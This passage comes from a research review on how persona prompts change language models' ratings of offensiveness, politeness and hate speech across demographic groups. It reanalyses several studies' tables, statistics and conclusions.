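On politeness, the same kind of push helped. The models rated emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58. Every profile in the table raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to every group's ratings. Asian annotators found the emails slightly less polite than average, but the Asian profile made tuned models rate them as more polite. This still improved the match, because the models' ratings rose from about 0.38 to 0.41, closer to the Asian annotators' average of about 0.55. Only five of the 11 profiles the researchers checked moved the ratings in the direction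 in which the group differed from the average.

### How much of the shift is stereotype

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype of the group rather than its judgments. They say that profiles raise offensiveness ratings whatever the group, but the table shows small falls for White people and men. Subtracting one row from another can separate the part of the shift that all profiles share from the part that depends on the group.

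Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.070 higher on average than White annotators. The gap between the Black and White profiles was 0.075 in base models and 0.106 in tuned models, so both kinds of model contained some real information about race. Base models reproduced the human gap almost exactly, though their ratings fell overall, while tuned models exaggerated it by half.

Pei and Jurgens, who collected these ratings, found no significant difference between men and women, and the two averages in the table differ by 0.003, so the models had almost no gender difference to reproduce. Yet tuned models rated comments 0.043 higher when prompted as women than as men, and base models rated them 0.018 higher. The woman profile alone added 0.039 to the tuned models' ratings.

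The politeness ratings are better evidence of a racial stereotype. Black annotators rated emails as 0.029 more polite than White annotators did, but tuned models rated them as 0.048 less polite under the Black profile than under the White one. Base models also rated them as less polite, by 0.032. On both tasks, then, the models rated the text more harshly under the Black profile, which matches Black annotators' ratings of the comments but not of the emails. An assumption that Black people take offence easily would produce this pattern, but two tasks with American annotators are too few to prove that the models rely on one.

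Models exaggerate similarly when they simulate survey answers. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

Race and gender personas have little real variation to reproduce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated that no single demographic attribute explained more than 2.6% of the variation in how people rated the same POPQUORN comment. They also asked models whether a reader's profile should change the general verdict, with "lower", "no change" and "higher" as the only options. The models nearly always chose "no change" unless the prompt also made them reason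 about the profile. The models seem to understate the profile's effect rather than exaggerate it, but a shift of a few hundredths would not show up with only three options.

Wang and colleagues also found that, across three datasets, adding a profile reduced the average squared error in predicting what share of a group would call a text offensive, from 0.263 to 0.230. Part of this drop may come from averaging alone. Without a profile, a model tends to give each text a single yes-or-no verdict, which is far from the truth for a group split 60 to 40. If the verdict varies between profiles for any reason, the average moves towards the middle and the error falls. Accuracy on whether most of the group found the text offensive barely changed, from 63.0% to 63.6%. These figures are also averaged over all groups, so they don't show whether predictions for Black annotators got better or worse.

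### Is instruction tuning the cause?

The 11 matched pairs are the main evidence that tuning causes the uneven effects. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and initial training, so those factors can't explain why profiles helped every group in the base versions but only some groups in the tuned ones.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the gains in base models is that they spread probability widely across the options, which *s* rewards. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread), base models averaged 0.919 and tuned models 0.274. The researchers checked this explanation with mode accuracy, which gives credit only when the model's most probable option is also the group's most common rating. The average gain in base models rose from 0.014 to 0.032 under this measure, while the average for tuned models stayed near zero. The effect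 kept the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups, although the gain for college graduates disappeared.

Refusals don't explain this either. In Sun and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-3.5 often declined to rate texts, especially when the prompt mentioned groups such as Black people. Here, the five letters received at least 99.7% of the probability in every tuned model, and adding a profile changed that share by less than 0.01 percentage points on offensiveness.

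Changing the wording of the prompt made more difference. In a second version, the model states its identity in an interview ("I am White") instead of receiving it as an instruction. For tuned models, the average Δ*s* fell by 0.020 and became negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men. For Black annotators it went from −0.027 (slightly different from the −0.033 in the main results) to −0.035. The harm to Black annotators therefore appears under both wordings, while the benefit to White annotators and men appears only under the first. Because Δ*s* fell less for Black annotators than for the average group, the gap between them and the other groups probably narrowed. For base models, Δ*s* barely changed and stayed positive for every group. The contrast between base and tuned models is thus more robust than the contrast between majority and minority groups.

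*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in three other comparisons of base and tuned models (two also from the OLMo 3 family). The models took on a group identity, such as Democrat or Protestant, and answered 59 survey questions about the economy. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. When asked instead to predict what percentage of a group would choose each answer, tuned models generally did better than base models. Tuning may therefore damage a model's ability to answer as a member of a group without damaging its knowledge of groups. That would explain why Amin and colleagues got good estimates for women from tuned models.

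Still, a pair of released models isn't a controlled experiment. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, including training to avoid harmful content, and the pairs can't show which kind matters. The 11 pairs also come from only five developers, so they are closer to five independent tests than to 11. The prompt format differed too, since tuned models received the prompt in their chat format and base models received it as plain text. In their abstract, Occhipinti and colleagues call tuning a "possible source" of the asymmetry. That fits the evidence better than their conclusion, which attributes the asymmetry to tuning.

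In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran an experiment that can establish a cause, though on cultural values instead of toxicity. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side in everyday dilemmas, such as individual freedom over the wishes of the group. With more training, the models failed more often to answer from the opposite side when told to, even on topics left out of the training. This was mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to that side. A little extra training on that skill brought Llama 3.1 back from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its preference for the trained side.

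This shows that one-sided tuning can make a model harder to steer, but the failure seems different from the one in the offensiveness test. The models of Dierking and colleagues gave the trained answer whatever the instruction, whereas the answers of the tuned models in the offensiveness test changed a lot under the Black profile. Dierking and colleagues also described the view that the model should take, while a persona prompt only names a group, and the model has to infer what its members think. A model could therefore follow the instruction and still get the group's view wrong.

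The people or programs that grade answers during tuning may contribute to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with the opinions of demographic groups and found that most reward models matched the groups better without a demographic prompt than with one. A language model trained on such scores could learn the same fault, but this link is untested.

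### The raters behind the largest effect

The offensiveness results all come from one English dataset, POPQUORN. If 13% of the 251 annotators were Black, as in the full dataset, there were about 33 Black annotators, and perhaps 17 Black women. The ratings have been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training, which would inflate their agreement with the annotators. The researchers also didn't check whether the most probable letter matches the answer a model would give in writing.

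The published margins of error are probably too narrow. For Black women on offensiveness, the 95% interval for Δ*s* runs from −0.132 to −0.051. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of the models and of each group's ratings of a text. When a text has only one rating from a group, every draw returns it, so the texts with the least information about the group add nothing to the interval's width. The interval is therefore a fairly good estimate of how much the result would vary with other models, but a much less reliable one of how much it would vary with other Black women.

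A different sample could easily change the size of the effect. Reversing its direction would take a larger difference between samples, because the tuned models seem to have been stricter by default than the Black annotators in this one. A new group of Black women would probably have to rate the comments as more offensive than the models do by default for a profile that raises the models' ratings to bring them closer to the group's.

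## When the persona belongs to the group being attacked

An in-group persona belongs to the group that a post is about or attacks, such as a Muslim persona judging an anti-Muslim post. Any other persona is out-group. People tend to feel more loyalty and empathy towards their own groups. If models behave similarly, those with in-group personas should catch more hate because they recognise coded insults, but should also flag more harmless posts because they are more sensitive to possible attacks. Models with out-group personas should miss more hate. Larger models with political personas have shown part of this pattern, but the evidence for race, religion and gender is weaker.

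### Six target groups, two personas each

Gajewska and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their 1,200 ToxiGen statements, about half of them hateful. They used a one-line prompt to give Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a persona, such as a Muslim data annotator, and asked it to identify hate speech. The out-group personas were White for statements about Black people and Mexicans, Catholic for those about Muslims and Jews, straight for those about LGBTQ people, and male for those about women.

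The F1 in the table averages two scores, one for finding hateful posts and one for finding harmless posts. The counts of missed posts are calculated from the published error rates.

| Target group (hateful posts) | F1, in-group | F1, out-group | F1, no persona | Missed, in-group | Missed, out-group | Missed, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people (90) | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 | 38 | 40 | 30 |
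| Mexicans (103) | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 | 72 | 75 | 64 |
| Muslims (111) | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 65 | 68 | 53 |
| Jews (93) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 | 56 | 56 | 46 |
| LGBTQ people (94) | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 | 61 | 70 | 56 |
| Women (92) | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 | 55 | 63 | 42 |

The in-group persona had a higher F1 score than the out-group persona for all six groups, consistent with the hypothesis. But the prompt without a persona scored higher than both for all six. This contradicts Gajewska and colleagues' statement that results without a persona typically fall between the in-group and out-group results.

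Across all the groups, Gemini missed 372 of the 583 hateful posts under out-group personas, 347 under in-group personas and 291 with no persona. It caught 25 more hateful posts with an in-group persona than with an out-group one, and another 56 with no persona, with about 14 more false alarms among the 617 harmless posts. On this dataset, a moderator who wanted to protect the targets would have done better to leave identity out of the prompt.

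Of the 25 posts, 17 concern LGBTQ people or women. This fits the errors that Gajewska and colleagues describe, in which out-group personas tended to miss stereotypes about these two groups, such as a statement that a man should be the head of the household and have the final word. The Black and White personas differed by two missed posts in 90, which could easily be chance.

The predicted difference in false alarms barely appeared. Gemini wrongly flagged about 26 harmless posts under in-group personas and 24 under out-group ones, and the counts differed by at most one post for any single group. Out-group personas were sometimes stricter and tended to flag people's reports of abuse, such as a statement listing the antisemitic names that others had called the speaker.

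### Personas written from Wikipedia

Gajewska and colleagues also tried a longer persona. The system picks keywords from the post, searches Wikipedia for them, writes a character from what it finds and judges the post as that character. One post was an argument that people born outside the US should not be allowed to live there. The system looked up nativism, xenophobia and immigration, and generated Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic in a small rural town who wants stricter border controls.

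With this method, the persona varies with the post it judges. The system received a post about immigration before it wrote the character, and it gave her an opinion about immigration. Her verdict then depends heavily on the model's assumptions about what rural Catholics think.

The table gives the results for both models, with the in-group persona first in each cell.

| Target group | Gemini: F1 | Gemini: false positive rate | Gemini: false negative rate | GPT-4.1 mini: F1 | GPT-4.1 mini: false positive rate | GPT-4.1 mini: false negative rate |
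|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.809 / 0.857 | 12% / 11% | 27% / 18% | 0.722 / 0.698 | 2% / 3% | 57% / 60% |
| Mexicans | 0.729 / 0.745 | 4% / 2% | 47% / 46% | 0.623 / 0.639 | 2% / 2% | 67% / 65% |
| Muslims | 0.637 / 0.579 | 6% / 2% | 60% / 70% | 0.640 / 0.626 | 4% / 3% | 61% / 63% |
| Jews | 0.650 / 0.602 | 16% / 12% | 52% / 62% | 0.522 / 0.526 | 9% / 8% | 79% / 79% |
| LGBTQ people | 0.781 / 0.727 | 7% / 23% | 37% / 32% | 0.744 / 0.712 | 2% / 2% | 48% / 54% |
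| Women | 0.822 / 0.731 | 5% / 4% | 32% / 50% | 0.783 / 0.754 | 3% / 4% | 42% / 46% |

The in-group persona had the higher F1 in eight of the 12 comparisons. But the White persona did better than the Black persona on posts about Black people on Gemini, and better than the Mexican persona on posts about Mexicans on both models. On Gemini, the straight persona wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless posts about LGBTQ people, compared with 7% for the LGBTQ persona, the opposite of the prediction.

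The longer personas did help Gemini. Averaged over the six groups, F1 rose from 0.658 to 0.738 for in-group personas and from 0.630 to 0.707 for out-group ones. These gains are almost equal, whereas the in-group personas should have gained more if the longer text had worked by supplying an insider's knowledge. The background from Wikipedia may have helped the model recognise coded hate, whichever persona it was given. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same Wikipedia text without a persona.

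Compared with no persona, the longer in-group personas raised Gemini's F1 for four groups and lowered it for Muslims and Jews. The average F1 for the longer out-group personas (0.707) was about the same as with no persona (0.705).

On Gemini, the differences in error rates between in-group and out-group judges grew with longer personas. The average gap in the false negative rate rose from about 4 points to 9, and the gap in the false positive rate from less than 1 point to 5. Yet Gajewska and colleagues conclude that longer personas reduce these differences. The gaps on GPT-4.1 mini were small, but the study used one-line personas only with Gemini, so it can't show that the longer personas were the reason.

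All these scores still measure agreement with ToxiGen's crowd workers, not with members of the groups under attack.

A question-answering test suggests that an in-group persona can make a model score as less biased against that group without making it more accurate about the group. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) gave seven models 192 personas and a set of questions that probe for stereotypes. Half of the questions can't be answered from the text, so the right answer is "unknown". All 18 personas whose groups appeared in the questions ranked better on bias against their own group than on bias in general, but worse on accuracy. The Christian persona, for example, was among the most biased overall but tied for least biased against Christians. The bias scores improved because the models tended to pick the persona's own group when they should have answered "unknown", and did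 so more often where this went against the stereotype.

### Disagreeing as often as people do

In their first test, Piot and Parapar calculated Cohen's kappa between the majority labels of two human groups, and between the answers of the two matching personas. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, after removing the "maybe" labels.

| Pair | Comments | People | Llama personas | Nemo personas | Qwen personas |
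|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,697 | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 213 | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 304 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 96 | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 102 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

In this test, Nemo's personas from different groups agreed with each other about as much as people from those groups did, except on ideology. Agreement was 0.678 between its male and female personas and 0.649 between real men and women. But in the study's other tests, which use far more comments, the same personas agreed with human labels no better than chance (kappa between −0.04 and −0.02).

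Both results can hold at once, because kappa between two personas never looks at the human labels. Suppose that people call 50 of 100 comments hateful. A model flags 50 comments as a man, but only 25 of them are among the hateful 50. It flags 50 as a woman, 42 of which it also flagged as a man, and again only 25 are hateful. The two personas give the same answer on 84 comments, the 42 that both flag and the 42 that neither does. Agreement by luck would be 50%, so

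kappa between the personas = (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68

Each persona matches people on 25 hateful and 25 harmless comments, or half of the total, so

kappa with people = (0.50 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0

Two personas can agree with each other because they share the same fault. A good pair must disagree by the right amount and about the right comments.

The study's baseline adds to the confusion because it doesn't measure the same thing as the persona scores. Piot and Parapar conclude that Nemo's personas improve on the prompt without a persona for every pair except ideology. For men and women, the score is 0.678 with personas and 0.532 without. The first score measures how often the two personas agree with each other. A prompt without a persona produces only one set of answers, so the second score must measure something else, and the paper's summary of its results indicates that it is agreement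 with the human majority.

A fairer comparison is between Nemo's agreement with people when it had no persona, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.71, and its agreement when it had one, which was about zero. The two sets of comments differ, but the gap is so large that the persona seems to have made Nemo's judgement much worse rather than improved it.

It is odd that one line about identity would have this effect on a working model. Qwen's results without a persona are also odd, since its kappa of between −0.11 and −0.23 is worse than random guessing. All three models also failed to flag a comment calling for another Holocaust under both kinds of persona prompt. A technical fault, such as matching some answers to the wrong comments, could produce results like these. Until someone repeats the experiment, Nemo's human-like figures are poor evidence that it can represent different groups.

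Llama's kappa of zero for Christians and atheists probably arose simply because one side gave the same answer to every comment, which always makes kappa zero. The Christian persona's agreement with people was also close to zero.

### Comments about one's own group

The second test of Piot and Parapar asks whether a group's judgements change when a comment is about that group. For group *A*, they calculate kappa between *A* and everyone outside *A*, once for comments that target *A* and once for all others:

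Δ(*A*) = kappa on comments about *A* − kappa on other comments

A persona's answers take the place of the group's majority label. The table shows every group targeted by more than 200 comments, except Christians.

| Group | Targeted comments | People: about the group | People: other comments | Δ, people | Δ, Llama personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,610 | 0.389 | 0.537 | −0.148 | −0.062 |
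| Women | 2,970 | 0.370 | 0.526 | −0.156 | +0.001 |
| White | 287 | 0.307 | 0.511 | −0.205 | +0.086 |
| Black | 610 | 0.669 | 0.473 | +0.195 | +0.080 |
| Gay | 216 | 0.685 | 0.478 | +0.207 | +0.329 |

Black and gay annotators agreed with outsiders more when the comment was about their own group, while men, women and White annotators agreed with outsiders less. Llama's male, Black and gay personas shifted in the same direction as the human annotators, its White persona shifted in the opposite direction, and its female persona hardly changed. The changes for gay annotators and for Llama's gay persona were not statistically significant. Nemo and Qwen showed no consistent pattern.

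Piot and Parapar describe a positive Δ as greater in-group sensitivity, but this is misleading. If Black annotators caught anti-Black hate that others missed, they would agree with outsiders less on those comments, and Δ would be negative. A negative Δ is also ambiguous, because women might be either stricter or more lenient than men about comments on women. Δ shows that judgements depend on the target, but to show whether members of the target group flag more comments, Piot and Parapar would need to report how many each group flagged.

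Some groups have too few comments to support any conclusion. The largest change among human annotators, −0.733 for straight people, is based on 16 comments, and the figure for atheists is based on 38.

### Asking a persona what someone else would think

Vicarious prompting asks a persona to predict another group's judgement instead of giving its own. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) applied the idea to US politics, comparing people's predictions of what another political side would find offensive with those of a GPT model. In the version of Piot and Parapar, the model might adopt the identity of a man and predict whether women would consider a comment hateful. If *A* is the persona and *B* the other group, the gain is

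Δ(*A*→*B*) = kappa of *A*'s prediction with *B*'s labels − kappa of *A*'s own view with *B*'s labels

Only Llama gained consistently. The last column gives the gain when the comparison is with the majority of all annotators instead of group *B*.

| Persona and group predicted | Own view | Prediction | Gain | Gain against all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, women | 0.173 | 0.441 | +0.268 | +0.199 |
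| Woman, men | 0.033 | 0.425 | +0.392 | +0.356 |
| White, Black | 0.168 | 0.466 | +0.298 | +0.285 |
| Black, White | 0.218 | 0.473 | +0.255 | +0.203 |
| Christian, atheists | 0.004 | 0.387 | +0.384 | +0.339 |
| Atheist, Christians | 0.081 | 0.399 | +0.318 | +0.228 |
| Liberal, conservatives | 0.502 | 0.509 | +0.007 | −0.002 |
| Conservative, liberals | 0.169 | 0.462 | +0.293 | +0.249 |
| Straight, gay people | 0.492 | 0.462 | −0.030 | +0.006 |
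| Gay, straight people | 0.344 | 0.434 | +0.091 | +0.086 |

Llama seems to have mostly got better at matching people in general, rather than particular groups. In the seven cases with a large gain, between 72% and 96% of the gain also appears when Llama is compared with the labels of all annotators (last column).

The predictions also scored within a narrow range, from 0.39 to 0.51, however low the persona's own view had scored. Personas that started near zero gained the most. One explanation is that vicarious prompting undoes damage done by the ordinary persona prompt, which tells the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". That instruction may lead the model to produce a caricature, and asking for a prediction instead may prevent this. Without any persona, Llama's kappa with the human majority was between 0.50 and 0.73 on the smaller sets of comments from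 the first test. Vicarious prompting may therefore be no better than leaving the persona out. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, which Piot and Parapar tested only on men and women, gained nothing from it.

### When personas agree too much

With vicarious prompting, Llama's male and female personas agreed with each other at 0.861, well above the 0.649 for real men and women. According to the paper's abstract, this setup comes closest overall to human patterns of disagreement. But the method is meant to preserve different views, so agreement above the human level is a fault. If about half of the 1,697 comments were hateful, real men and women disagreed on roughly 300 of them and the two personas on roughly 120. The personas then missed at least 180 of the human disagreements, and more if some of their own 120 were on different comments. Piot and Parapar acknowledge that such high agreement may flatten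 real differences between groups.

The examples show models both missing a real gender difference and producing a false one. One comment likened a woman to a whale and welcomed her being "harpooned". Most women called it hateful and most men didn't, but each model gave the same answer under male and female personas. Men and women agreed that a racist comment about lynching was hateful, but all three models' answers changed with the persona's gender. Llama flagged it only under the male persona, while Nemo and Qwen flagged it only under the female one.

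Longer persona prompts made Llama's male and female personas agree more. Kappa between them rose from 0.258 with the one-line prompt to 0.579 with a prompt that describes the identity as central to the person's life, and to 0.937 with a prompt that adds a life history. The 70B model reached 0.898 with the one-line prompt.

The wording of the life history may explain why the personas converged. In it, the persona has heard language that demeans people like them and has seen outsiders dismiss the harm. The male and female versions differ only in the stated identity, so the male persona may have gained the experience that was meant to distinguish the female one. Gajewska and colleagues instead wrote separate characters for each identity, and on Gemini their longer personas grew further apart. Whether a longer persona separates groups or merges them therefore depends on what the extra text contains.

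### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group should recognise when a reclaimed slur is a greeting, a joke or a mark of pride, and flag fewer of these posts. A model given an in-group persona should therefore flag more attacks but fewer reclaimed uses. This makes reclaimed slurs a useful test of whether the persona adds knowledge or only makes the model stricter, because a model that simply flags more posts will catch more attacks but also silence more of the people the persona is supposed to represent.

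In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) looked for both of these shifts by inserting the word "black" or "conservative" into neutral descriptions of people, such as a hotel receptionist who hates fake news. Two small open models, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B, then used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the toxicity of posts in African American English and of anti-Black posts.

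| | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, African American English | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| Qwen, anti-Black posts | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Mistral, African American English | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Mistral, anti-Black posts | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Qwen's averages moved in both expected directions, but by less than a tenth of a point. Mistral's average moved opposite to the expected direction on anti-Black posts. Only Qwen's effect on anti-Black posts was statistically significant.

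Ratings of individual posts changed much more. Qwen's Black personas rated a casual greeting containing the n-word 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did, and two other friendly uses of the word 1.36 and 1.16 points lower. Fröhling and colleagues take this as a sign that the word "black" makes the model aware of reclaimed use. The result is encouraging, but these are the three largest differences in the set, and some of the gap may come from the conservative personas being harsher, as conservative people were in the human data. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* found less subtlety. People with more racist beliefs rate anti-Black tweets as less offensive and tweets in African American English as more offensive. In most of the seven models, the personas' ratings didn't separate the two kinds of tweet this way.

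A persona prompt describes the reader of a post, but whether a slur is reclaimed depends largely on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that identify the post's author. They turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and filled them with eight anti-LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author didn't. Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm the annotators were given, which counts most kinds of harm only if an outsider wrote the post.

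With no information about the author, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 97% and a precision of 18% against the labels for in-group authors. Flagging every post would have given a precision of 15.5%, so the model barely distinguished harmful posts from harmless ones. These figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless posts. Stating that an in-group member had written the post raised its F1 only to 0.39. Four worked examples with explanations helped more, reducing the share of harmless posts flagged to a little over a third for GPT-3.5 and about a fifth for Llama 2. With these examples, Mistral also flagged fewer posts, but it missed most of the harmful ones.

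Dorn and colleagues report that all the models did worst on the 464 posts whose text shows that the author is an insider, for example by saying "us". F1 was at most 0.24 on these posts, and much of this is because few of them were harmful (only about 15, the recall figures imply). GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with 80% of harmless posts overall. The lower rate suggests that the model made some use of the clues, though it is still very high.

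A third approach is to explain reclaimed use in the prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a slur against women. It covered four general models and four moderation systems, all based on models from 2024 or earlier. Their agreement with the majority vote of annotators from the targeted communities, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, agreement was worse than chance for nearly every system, and the highest kappa was 0.04. WildGuard, a tool designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

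Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised F1 for four systems, including GPT-4o, and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most, from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds. Whichever label the models chose, they repeated words from the definitions in their explanations. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

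In-group annotators don't agree on these posts either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the source of these 300 posts, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six to nine members of the relevant community to judge each one. Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.33 on any question, and between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report a post if its author was an insider. Dorn and colleagues measured much higher agreement on a similar question, with a kappa of 0.80, but they had given their annotators a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked what each person would want.

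The annotators changed their answers depending on the supposed author, but for posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's scores were close to those answers only when the author was an outsider. The average gap between its score and the share of Black annotators who would report a post was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. A Black persona might narrow the second gap by flagging less, but it would then miss more of the outsiders' posts that Black annotators would report. The model would need to know who wrote the post to get both cases right.

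## Which gaps remain under better prompts and combined prompts

Atil and colleagues compared a one-line persona prompt with two longer prompts, then combined the answers from all three. The longer prompts and the combination both brought models closer to most groups' labels. Neither closed the gap between the groups whose labels the models match best and worst, and the combination widened the gap between White women and Black women, whose labels the models match less well, compared with the default prompt.

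### Four prompts for the same post

The study covers four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion) and four counterparts that reason in writing before they answer. Each of the eight models judged posts from Social Bias Frames under eight race-gender personas, giving 64 model-persona pairs.

The default prompt asks for an expert's verdict, and the persona prompt asks how, say, a Black woman would feel about the post.

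The third prompt replaces the identity with a value profile, a short description of what someone cares about. To write one for Black women, the researchers picked 14 posts on which annotators had disagreed, seven that Black women had called offensive and seven that they had not. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described the values behind these judgments, and the researchers put that description in the prompt.

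Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, invented the method for individuals rather than groups. They gave each rater a separate profile and trained a second model to predict the rater's other answers from it. To measure how much a profile tells that model, they compared its average loss, *H*, with and without the profile:

usable information = *H*(without the profile) − *H*(with the profile)

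The loss for one rating is −log of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. If a profile raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.70, the loss falls by about 0.15. On four large datasets, profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings they summarised. Demographic details generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions.

A result from Sorensen and colleagues casts doubt on group profiles. They sorted the raters of chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset into two clusters by profile, and the clusters kept 60% of the usable information. The clusters differed mainly in how sensitive the raters were to toxicity in general. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. A single profile for all Black women therefore has to average over people who may differ more from each other than from people in other groups. Sorensen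 and colleagues left it to future work to study whom profiles represent badly.

The fourth prompt is a persona prompt that another model has rewritten. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, describe the method, which works in a loop:

1. The model answers a batch of questions with the current prompt.
2. An evaluation scores the answers.
3. A second model, the optimiser, reads the results and writes criticisms of the answers.
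4. The optimiser explains how the prompt should change to meet those criticisms.
5. It writes a new prompt, and the loop starts again.

In one example, a model's first prompt for a counting question was to think step by step. The final version was to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

Atil and colleagues ran this loop separately for every model and persona, using GPT-4o to optimise the prompts for accuracy, with 100 examples for training and 100 for validation. With 100 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which may be why some optimised prompts did worse than using no persona. On Llama 70B, the optimised prompt for Asian women had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for the default prompt and 0.73 for the plain persona.

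### Counting wins

To decide whether one prompt beat another, the researchers used McNemar's test. If *b* is the number of posts that only the first prompt got right and *c* the number that only the second got right, the test calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose that, among the roughly 3,090 test posts for Black women, only the persona prompt is right on 190 and only the default prompt is right on 140. The test statistic is (190 − 140)² / (190 + 140) = 7.6. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the persona prompt is significantly more accurate, by 1.6 percentage points.

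The table counts significant wins and losses against the default prompt across the eight models. The last column is a learned combination of all four prompts.

| Persona | Persona prompt | Optimised prompt | Value profile | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 5 to 2 | 8 to 0 |
| White men | 7 to 0 | 8 to 0 | 7 to 0 | 8 to 0 |
| Asian women | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 7 to 0 | 8 to 0 |
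| Asian men | 7 to 1 | 7 to 0 | 7 to 0 | 8 to 0 |
| Hispanic women | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 0 |
| Hispanic men | 4 to 1 | 4 to 2 | 5 to 0 | 8 to 0 |
| Black women | 2 to 1 | 4 to 0 | 5 to 0 | 8 to 0 |
| Native men | 1 to 0 | 8 to 0 | 6 to 0 | 7 to 0 |
| All 64 pairs | 34 to 7 | 43 to 5 | 42 to 8 | 58 to 0 |

If the prompts made no difference, about three of the 64 tests would be significant by chance, split between wins and losses. There were far more wins than that. Both richer prompts also beat the plain persona more often than they lost to it, by 23 to 12 for the optimised prompt and 25 to 13 for the value profile. Against each other, they were almost level, at 19 to 18.

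The rows are harder to compare because a prompt needs a larger improvement to win in a smaller group. If two prompts disagree on 10% of posts, a win takes a gain of 0.4 points for White women and 3.4 points for Native men. This may explain why the persona prompt has only one win for Native men, but it doesn't explain the results for Hispanic women, for whom a gain of about 1.2 points would be enough.

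The eight wins for Native men under the optimised prompt look doubtful for another reason. Only about 141 of the group's examples are outside the test set, but the optimiser was supposed to receive 200. Unless it received fewer for this group or used some examples twice, it also used at least 59 of the 330 test posts.

### Combining four answers

The four prompts often make different mistakes, so a combination could be more accurate than any one of them. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. A weighted vote gives more say to the prompts that were more accurate on training data. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that under certain conditions the best possible weight for a yes-or-no question is

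weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A prompt with 80% accuracy is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so its vote multiplies the odds of its answer by four. If the votes are independent given the true label, the odds from different prompts multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives this prompt a weight of log 4, or 1.39. A prompt with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, and one that guesses at random gets zero. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also makes this argument.

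For prompts of similar quality, these weights hardly matter. Accuracies of 74%, 76%, 77% and 78% give weights between 1.05 and 1.27, so three votes always outweigh one, as in an ordinary majority vote, and the weights decide only two-two ties. As expected, the log-odds weights did about as well as a simpler weighting by accuracy. Both had 50 wins and no losses against the default prompt.

The conditions of the proof don't hold here either. The votes from four prompts to one model aren't independent, because they share that model's systematic errors. Ai and colleagues also treat the possible answers as equally likely before the vote, but Hispanic women called 65% of the posts they rated offensive. A calculation that accounted for this would add log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.6, to the "offensive" side for this group, which is roughly half a vote.

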